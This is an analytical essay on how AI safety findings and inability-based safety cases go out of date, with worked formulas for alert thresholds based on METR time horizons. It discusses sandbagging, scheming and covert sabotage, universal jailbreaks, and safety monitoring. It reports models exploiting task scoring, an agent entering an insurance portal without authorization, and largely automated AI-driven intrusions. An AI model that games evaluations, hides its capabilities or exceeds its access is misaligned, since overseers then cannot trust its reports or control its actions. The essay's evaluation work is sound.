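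NCSC's judgements also changed between the two documents. In 2024, it expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), and it thought finding and exploiting software flaws would still depend on human experts in the near term. By May 2025, it judged that the most significant development to 2027 would "highly likely" come from using AI to help find and exploit those flaws. The later judgement has held up well, as Anthropic's Mythos was doing this work on a large scale within about a year.

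The NCSC judgement most at risk of becoming outdated is that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people will have to stay involved. Four months after NCSC published it, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic said that 80% to 90% of the operations ran without human intervention, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. People still did the rest, so the judgement held, but by a smaller margin.

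OpenAI's Astra came closer to full automation in September 2026. It can find and exploit unknown flaws, which covers the hardest parts of an attack but not necessarily all of it, and OpenAI observed this ability in testing, not in a criminal campaign. Xinhua's *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026) reports that in June another OpenAI system, an agent, had entered an Australian health insurance data portal without authorization and opened non-public files. NCSC's outlook is about what "threat actors" do with AI, so it does not cover an intrusion that no attacker ordered.

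By December 2026, none of these events had clearly refuted the judgement, partly because of how NCSC worded it. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so even one fully automated attack would not prove the estimate wrong. "To 2027" is also ambiguous, which NCSC could have avoided by giving an exact date. The outlook has less than a month left if the phrase means the start of that year, and more than a year if it means the end.

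### Interim updates to the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI, with help from more than 100 experts and backing from over 30 countries and international organizations. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and used material finalized in late 2024. The report was planned as an annual publication, but two shorter "Key Updates" came out before the next edition. They were released on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

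Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, wrote in the first update that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The main reason was the spread of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that these models were new and of uncertain importance when the first edition appeared. By October, millions of people used them daily. Over the same months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours.

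The first update covered capabilities and their effect on several risks, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. Focused updates like these are quick to produce, but readers can't assume that an omitted topic hasn't changed. The writers may have judged that it had changed little, or they may not have looked at it again.

Successive documents may also report figures for different success rates. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. The October update's figure of "over two hours" is for tasks that the systems complete only half the time, so the lower figure in the later report doesn't mean that AI got worse.

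The 2026 edition came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. The Active Site trial finished in August 2025, but Hong and colleagues published it about two weeks after the new edition came out. The next edition will be the first that can include the trial. If it appears in early 2027, that will be about a year and a half after the trial's last session. Updates shorten the delay between publication and review, but not the delay between the experiment and its publication.

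Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel similarly warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

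### Writing down the scope and the expiry date

Hong and colleagues are unusually careful about scope. They put "Mid-2025" in their title, list the models, and warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also point out that they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. What their paper lacks is an expiry date. A short version of the finding that includes one might read:

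A trial that ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 tested whether leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, help novices do laboratory work. Of the 77 novices given the models, 5.2% completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had only the internet. The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that the models doubled the completion rate. It does not cover experts, specialized biology software, or any model released after it ended. The result can be cited as evidence about current AI until 22 February 2026, or until the release of a model that clearly outperforms the tested models on biology benchmarks, whichever comes first.

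The date in this example is six months after the last session but only four days after Hong and colleagues published, because almost all of the six months had passed by then. If the six months had started at publication, the same data would have counted as current evidence until August 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The second condition may have applied even before publication, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The part about the 153 participants never expires. A positive finding needs different conditions, such as a review if the developer withdraws the model or changes its safeguards.

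An obvious objection to expiry dates is that they are guesses about future progress, and people guess badly. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double novices' success rate in the Active Site trial, which used models that already existed, but the trial found no increase. People who misjudge existing models will probably also misjudge when a finding about them will stop being valid. NCSC meant its first outlook to last two years but replaced it after fifteen months. Authors may also choose dates that suit them, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to prefer a distant one.

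If the date is left out, readers have to guess it themselves, and they usually know less about the study than its authors do. The date only has to mark when someone should check the finding, not to predict when it will become false, so a date that is too early leads to an unnecessary review. A date that is too late is more dangerous because readers may take it as a guarantee. The condition about better models is meant to guard against that error. If authors explain how they chose the date, for example from the average time between major releases over the past year, readers can more easily spot a self-serving one.

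An expiry date is useful only if somebody can still act when it arrives. The METR essay limits its proposal for regular trials to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a hosted model. A developer can't do this after publishing a model's weights, so before relying on a finding that the model gives no significant help, it has to allow for everything other people might later add to the model.

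## Safety cases that depend on what a model cannot do

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in such industries develop a safety case from the start of a system's design until its decommissioning. AI developers use safety cases mainly for release decisions and have so far relied largely on inability arguments. These arguments are easy to make for a weak model, but they are the first to fail as AI improves, because developers mainly work to make their models more capable.

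### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The top-level *claim* in a safety case, such as "releasing this model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks", is usually too broad to test. The writer breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to compare with *evidence*, such as test scores or expert opinion. The writer also gives *arguments* for why the narrower claims support the broader one, and each argument depends on *assumptions*.

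*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies on two types of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack, and assumes that the list is complete. Substitution replaces something nobody can safely measure with something they can. For example, a developer can't let a model attack a real power station, so it tests the model on hacking puzzles and assumes that a model that fails them would also fail to attack the power station. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as "the puzzles are harder than real attacks". The writers of a safety case list the defeaters so that somebody has to answer each one.

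### A short inability argument

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model, M, to the public through its own servers, and worries that someone with no hacking experience might use M to break into a water company's control system. A short safety case might run:

1. To succeed, the novice would need M to bring them up to the level of a trained apprentice at finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. In tests in November 2026, M did not bring novices up to that level.
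3. No novice could get substantially more out of M than the testers did.
4. Offering M through the developer's servers is therefore safe enough, as far as this harm is concerned.

| Step | Tied to M? | Tied to a date? | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm requires the capability | No | Yes | Novices break into similar systems with less help, perhaps because criminals now sell ready-made attack tools |
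| 2. M lacks the capability | Yes | No, if M is a fixed snapshot | M passes when someone repeats the test, or it turns out that the testers counted refusals as failures |
| 3. The tests reflect what users could achieve | Yes | Yes | A new public scaffold raises M's score well above the testers' result |
| 4. This deployment is safe enough | Yes | Yes | The developer gives M new tools, or releases its weights |

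Steps 2 and 3 can become outdated in the same way as the premises behind an uplift study's finding of no significant help. Step 1 depends on how well the water company defends itself and on what else an attacker can buy, but readers may mistake it for a permanent fact because it doesn't mention a model version or a test. Step 4 also contains a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which testing cannot settle. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already made that judgement.

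Even a long run of failures can be weak evidence for step 3. If M fails at a task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests therefore need to include many more attempts than an attacker could make, or the case has to explain why a failed attempt would have consequences for the attacker, such as being caught.

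### Published templates

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute expanded this kind of argument into a template for safety cases about cyberattack risk. The developer starts with the easiest ways to cause serious harm, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then chooses puzzles that test whether the model can find and exploit flaws, and sets the pass marks by measuring how people at different skill levels perform.

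A low score counts as evidence of inability only if the developer can rule out that the testers didn't try hard enough and that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The template suggests watching public leaderboards such as GAIA and SWE-bench for elicitation techniques that the testers missed. It addresses sandbagging mainly by fine-tuning the model on examples of success, since sandbagging would be hard to sustain under that training.

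Nobody can test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so for such attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the case when the threat changes, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. The emergency procedure is useless for an open-weight model, and Goemans and colleagues accept that a safety case for one may need more foresight from the start.

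The 2024 template describes sandbagging as hypothetical and current models as very unlikely to be capable of it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. A developer who fills in the template today would need much stronger evidence on this point than was expected in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) had sketched a simpler version, in which the developer lists dangerous capabilities and shows that the model has none of them. They warned that this sketch might not be sound even for near-term systems.

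Google DeepMind has published a full inability case for a named model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, a model could cause severe harm this way only if it were as stealthy as the best humans and also had basic *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Google's tests suggested that the model lacked both abilities. The argument requires only one of them to be missing, so it could still hold if one set of tests were wrong.

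Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in DeepMind's safety case that Gemini lacks the ability to scheme, and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini performed poorly on Google's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. The incident shows that a single change that passes ordinary checks can do enormous damage, though the comparison is imperfect because a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, has a motive to conceal.

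The reviewers' complaints about the assumed model are harder to answer. Google's case does not specify whether "the model" means Gemini alone or Gemini with its scaffold, memory and tools. It also lacks a justified period of validity, even though Google has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that Gemini must lack for the case to hold. For example, an assistant that understands its own situation is more useful to customers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. They could not tell whether Google had used its case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

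### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases*, in which the writer links each important assumption to a monitored indicator. A large enough change in the indicator triggers a review of the case. For step 3 of the argument about M, the indicator could be M's best published score on a similar set of hacking puzzles. For step 1, it could be the skill level of the people behind recent attacks on water companies.

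*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026) recommends that developers date every piece of evidence, record which system version it came from, and compare each new version with the one before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes similar practices for certificates issued by outside auditors. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and would define which changes require a new evaluation. Auditors would check fast-changing conditions, such as the behaviour of a hosted model, continuously and automatically, and slower-changing ones less often.

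Indicators can only reveal problems that somebody anticipated, and some reveal them too late. For example, if the indicator is the number of successful attacks, the review starts after the harm. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, even when monitoring suggests it should be withdrawn.

No frontier developer appears to have published a safety case that links a live indicator to each assumption, but some use parts of the idea. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the assessment. Google's framework allows for updates to safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", although *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the framework could better explain what would make an update necessary.

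Google's rules also leave a gap where an indicator would be most useful. Google calls its most serious thresholds critical capability levels, and it plans a safety case only for a model that has reached one. If a model has reached neither a critical level nor one of the lower levels that Google tracks, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is an inability argument, but the rules don't require a safety case that sets out its assumptions and defeaters.

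Cotra (2026) sees this as a wider problem, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Until they do, auditors and automatic monitors have no precise assumption to watch.

### How inability arguments have run out

Before October 2024, Anthropic judged its models by tests it had specified in advance. It then began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold, so a lack of evidence that the model was dangerous was no longer enough for it to pass.

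In May 2025 Anthropic could not make this kind of safety case for Claude Opus 4 on chemical and biological weapons, so it activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, these include automatic real-time screening of conversations, vetting of users who need exemptions, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

The argument for releasing the model then depended mainly on the premise that few people could get its help to make a weapon, and no longer on the premise that it couldn't help a novice make one. A *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on many requests, would make the new premise false even if the model and its test scores stayed the same. Anthropic continually searches for new universal jailbreaks and pays outsiders who find them. This is probably the closest any developer has come to monitoring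 an assumption the way a dynamic safety case requires.

A safety case based on what a model cannot do can hold for longer if the model is weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic still offered Claude Sonnet 4 with only the less extensive ASL-2 protections because the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry was noticeably weaker than that of Claude Opus 4.6.

Safety cases about misalignment changed in a similar way, but more slowly. In its current policy, Anthropic expects that the first safety cases about AI sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations", and that later ones will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The August 2026 report combines several kinds of evidence. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the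 potential harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

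The review was relatively light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusion after the company read their draft. They had no commercial reason to minimize the report's weaknesses, so their agreement that the risk was low carries some weight. However, they based that conclusion on narrower grounds than Anthropic did.

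Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of serious covert sabotage, a 20% chance that it would attempt it if capable, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is the product of the three, 0.2%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises 25-fold to 5%. To return the risk to 0.2%, the developer would have to reduce the combined chance of an attempt and a safeguard failure from 10% to 0.4%. METR found the evidence on both of these factors inadequate.

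Capability limits are also becoming harder to demonstrate. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends from earlier models and on mistakes such as misreading subtle instructions. Automating research is a different ability from covert sabotage, but in both cases, once a model passes most of the available tests, the argument that it lacks the ability has to rest on judgement until harder tests exist.

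By November METR had also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give warning, so a model can cross it and still pose little risk. But once a model may have crossed it, the developer can no longer cite the model's distance from the threshold as evidence of safety.

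### Carrying a case over to a successor

Writing a new safety case for every update would be slow and often pointless. Anthropic tried to avoid this in its first sabotage risk report, in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also applied its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope. The February 2026 report used a simpler boundary for research automation. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that section covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview fell outside that boundary because it was more capable. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion even for the models it covered.

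If the best model can't do something dangerous, a weaker one can't either, but this follows only if "weaker" means weaker in that specific ability. A small model trained mainly on biology might score far below Opus 4.6 on general tests but above it on a test of the dangerous ability.

A model's safety case also applies to its successor if the successor matches the original in every respect the argument relies on. For an inability argument, this means the successor scores no higher on the dangerous tasks, gains no more from better scaffolds or fine-tuning, and has no additional tools when deployed. An overall benchmark score doesn't reliably measure any of these. If the case includes evidence about the model's goals, the training method matters too, because equally capable models can have different tendencies.

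Even two versions of one model may differ too much for the same safety case to cover both. The February report separately considers a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. An argument that the original model lacks a capability would also apply to this version, provided that the testers had not counted refusals as inability, but an argument based on the original's safeguards would not.

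Anthropic's current policy allows the company to analyse similar models together "with appropriate justification" but does not define "similar". The misalignment section of the August report focuses on Mythos 5 and a second model that it calls only "Model 2". Outsiders can't judge whether a later release resembles a model they can't identify. The justification should therefore list the properties the models share and give the test results that support each one.

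Google comes closer to a definition. It requires a new assessment of a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition sensibly focuses on the safety argument rather than general progress. But it also gives Google considerable discretion, particularly if nobody has written down the original argument in enough detail to see what would undermine it.

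A later document can also carry over a conclusion from an earlier one by referring to it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and refers to the August report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also describes the two models' overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any models Anthropic has released. Being better at hacking does not necessarily make a model better at covert sabotage, but a reader who wants to rely on the August analysis has to check which of its claims Anthropic tested again on the new models.

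Small permitted differences add up from one successor to the next, as they do under a moving baseline, and the effect is larger if the harm requires several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps and M completes each one independently 60% of the time, so it completes the whole attack about 8% of the time. A developer treats each new model as similar to the last if its success rate per step is no more than 5 percentage points higher. After four such successors, the rate per step can reach 80%, and the whole attack then succeeds about 33% of the time. A new scaffold, a longer time limit and web access may also each look minor to the team that approves it, but they all weaken the same premise.

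Anthropic's rule guards against gradual increases in capability less well than Google's comparison with the last fully assessed version. Between its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. A system card can count as such an analysis, and Anthropic publishes one with each release. The model used for comparison can therefore change every time, and a series of modest upgrades might never require the separate analysis. Risk Reports are due every three to six months, and the next one would cover the accumulated change, but by then users could have had the stronger models for months.

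A safety case can prevent this by naming the model that supplied its evidence and limiting how much successors can differ from that model in total. For M, the developer could state that the case covers any successor that completes each step of the attack no more than 65% of the time, using the best scaffold available when that successor is tested. The second successor in the example, at 70%, would then need its own safety case.

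## How large a safety buffer must be

A capability threshold helps only if the developer learns in time that a model has reached it. Developers test at intervals, and their tests are inexact, so they have to act at a lower measured level, called the *alert threshold*. The *safety buffer* is the margin between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. Its size should depend on the time between tests, how fast capability could grow in that time and how inaccurate the tests could be.

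### Effective compute and time horizons

An assessor needs a unit of progress to size a buffer. One such unit is *effective compute*, training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that would have come from training the old model with K times the computation. A better training method can therefore give a new model four times its predecessor's effective compute without any extra chips. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, multiplying 4.2-fold growth from computation, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from techniques applied after training. Outsiders can rarely check such figures because they don't know how the model was trained.

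The other common unit is METR's *time horizon*, usually reported as the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and takes an average (the geometric mean) of their successful times as each task's length. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

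Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the chance reaches 80% only when t is a quarter of h or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives time horizons close to that ratio for recent models, with 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

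METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

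### How revisions changed the horizons

METR has had to keep adding longer tasks. The tasks used to determine the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less (METR 2026, February progress report), and models were becoming too capable for them. A larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, replaced the first in January 2026. On the new set, progress since 2023 looked about 20% faster, with time horizons doubling about every 131 days. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

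Estimates of individual models' time horizons have changed far more than estimates of the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case, because METR used it in a March research note to show how much the analyst's choices affect the result. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives another estimate from a different set of tasks.

| How the analyst calculated it | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
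|---|---|
| First published figure, February 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
| After METR corrected a mistake in fitting the curve | about 12 hours |
| Corrected, without the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Corrected, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| WeirdML tasks | about 38 hours |

In the fourth row, the horizon falls even though the model is credited with extra successes, because those successes replace failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallow, so it stretches further to the right. Without them, the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% sooner.

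METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the March note, often a factor of two in either direction. Task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's value because METR had no usable human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

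METR's March correction cut the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a sixth but left the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. WeirdML puts the same model's horizon at three times METR's estimate but gives a similar doubling time of 4.8 months. Assessors therefore know the speed of progress better than they know any one model's horizon, and a buffer has to allow generously for error in the horizon. A threshold stated in hours should also name the version of the task set, because a revision to the tasks could push a model over the threshold even if the model hasn't changed.

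### A formula for the alert threshold

Suppose testers measure a model's horizon at M hours and will test again after Δ months. The true horizon could be above M by then for three reasons.

The measurement may be too low by a factor u, so the horizon today could be M × u. Users may get more out of the model than the testers did, which multiplies it by e, the expected gain from better elicitation. And the developer's models will improve in the meantime. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(Δ/d) between assessments. The model is safely below the capability threshold T only if

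M × u × e × 2^(Δ/d) < T

Dividing both sides by the three factors gives the alert threshold A, the highest measurement that still leaves enough room:

A = T / (u × e × 2^(Δ/d))

Suppose the threshold is 32 hours, u and e are both 2, assessments are six months apart, and the doubling time is four months. Growth contributes a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83, so the three factors multiply to about 11.3, and A is 32 / 11.3, or about 2.8 hours. A model measured at 4 hours therefore triggers the alert, even though its measured horizon is only an eighth of the threshold. Allowing for error and elicitation, its horizon could already be 16 hours, which is one doubling short of 32. A finding that this model is below the threshold could therefore be relied on for only four months, and the next assessment is six months away.

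The choice of u = 2 has some support in METR's estimates. The choice of e = 2 is much closer to a guess, because published gains from better scaffolds are mostly in percentage points on some benchmark and don't convert into hours. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Alert threshold | Does a 4-hour model trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 hours | Yes |
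| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.4 hours | No |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 2.5 hours | Yes |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 1 hour | Yes |
| Three months between assessments | 4.8 hours | No |
| Measurement error of 5.5 | 1 hour | Yes |
| No growth, because the claim covers one fixed snapshot | 8 hours | No |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for models from 2019 to 2024. An assessor still using that estimate in 2026 would have passed the 4-hour model. But for any doubling time in the later interval of 104 to 158 days, the alert threshold is between 2.4 and 3.6 hours, so the 4-hour model would trigger an alert.

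The 5.5-fold error also comes from a real estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the March estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate. Covering the whole interval requires a far larger buffer than the usual factor of two.

The last row shows that the formula depends on what the assessment is meant to cover. A claim about a fixed snapshot needs room only for error and elicitation, because the snapshot doesn't grow. A claim about whatever the developer will have trained by the next assessment also needs the growth term. The formula could also count elicitation twice. METR picks a suitable scaffold for each new model, so its doubling time already includes some of the progress in scaffolds. The factor e should therefore cover only what skilled users could add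 to the same model beyond the testers' result.

The past year's models provide a rough test of the example. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours and would have set off the 2.8-hour alert. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By the next assessment, therefore, the test could no longer show whether the best model was below 32 hours. By November 2026 the leading models had horizons of about a working week, which is above 32 hours, although on a different set of tasks. The alert would have come early, a year before that, but a developer that had waited for a measurement close to the threshold would have had no usable test.

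### When growth is abrupt or the tests run out

The growth term assumes a steady exponential, but individual releases don't follow one. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five. That is a 2.4-fold increase, compared with the roughly 1.5-fold increase expected from a four-month doubling time. Some of the difference may be measurement error. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative.

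A faster trend uses up more of the buffer than a single jump does. Doubling the rate of progress halves the doubling time d, which squares the growth term. In the example, the growth term rises from 2.83 to 8, and the correct alert threshold falls to one hour. If the developer discovered the faster trend only at the next assessment, a model that had passed at 2.5 hours could by then have successors at 80 hours, including error and elicitation.

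There is some evidence that this is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. Time horizons suggest a much smaller change, with the doubling time falling from about 4.2 months to 3.6. The two figures needn't conflict, since the first describes progress at a single company and the second compares public models on a set of tasks. A developer whose internal progress has sped up should use its own faster rate in the formula,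 because the buffer has to cover its next model.

No assumed doubling time can account for a true break in the trend, such as a new training method that multiplies the horizon by ten in one step. The whole buffer in the example is only slightly more than tenfold, so such a jump would use up almost all of it, even if the measurement had been perfect and the elicitation complete.

Buffers also fail when models reach the limit of what the test can measure. Time Horizon 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not directly measure a model at the 32-hour threshold. The alert threshold avoids this problem by moving the decision down to 2.8 hours, where there are plenty of tasks. However, with the same inputs and a reliable limit of 16 hours, the highest capability threshold the test could support is 16 × 11.3, or about 180 hours. If the capability threshold were one working year, even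 the alert threshold would be above the test's reliable limit.

When a model nears the ceiling of a test, its measured horizon can be too high or too low. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, typically because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, which inflates the horizon. But once a model solves nearly every task, the result gives only a lower bound on its horizon. An assessor should then treat the alert as triggered, since there is no upper figure to put into the formula.

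The scale is uneven at the bottom too. When Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For a capability threshold of 4 hours, the example's inputs would put the alert at about 21 minutes, within the range where difficulty barely changes. A model could score well below the alert when tested, then reach it after a very modest improvement.

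A more basic objection is that the horizon describes the wrong kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

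Naam's comparison uses extrapolations from a general capability index, so it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But it matters for anyone who sets the threshold T by imagining a real job. If 32 hours of benchmark work corresponds to one hour of ordinary research, an alert at 2.8 hours is far too cautious. The assessor has to express the threshold and the alert in terms of the same kind of task, ideally one close to the harm in question.

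### The 6× buffer and alert thresholds in practice

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a new assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute and for a sixfold buffer below the threshold. Effective compute could grow fourfold before the next assessment, which left a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4) to cover all kinds of error combined.

The policy also required a new assessment every three months, to catch improvements made without retraining. Anthropic later estimated that such techniques added a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.3 in three months. That leaves room for a measurement error of only about 14%. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would individually have exceeded that margin.

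The sixfold buffer and the 11.3-fold buffer in the example use different units, so they can't be compared directly, but a crude conversion is possible. At 35-fold a year, sixfold growth takes about six months. METR's horizon doubled every seven months over roughly the same period, so it grew 1.8-fold in six months. If both trends measured the same progress, Anthropic's buffer would have put the alert for a 32-hour threshold at about 18 hours.

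Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Testers instead had to forecast informally how far elicitation would improve and how the model would score at the next round of tests. These are the same quantities as e and the growth term, but without a rule for combining them. If a model scored just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, which restores the margin by slowing growth without moving the alert.

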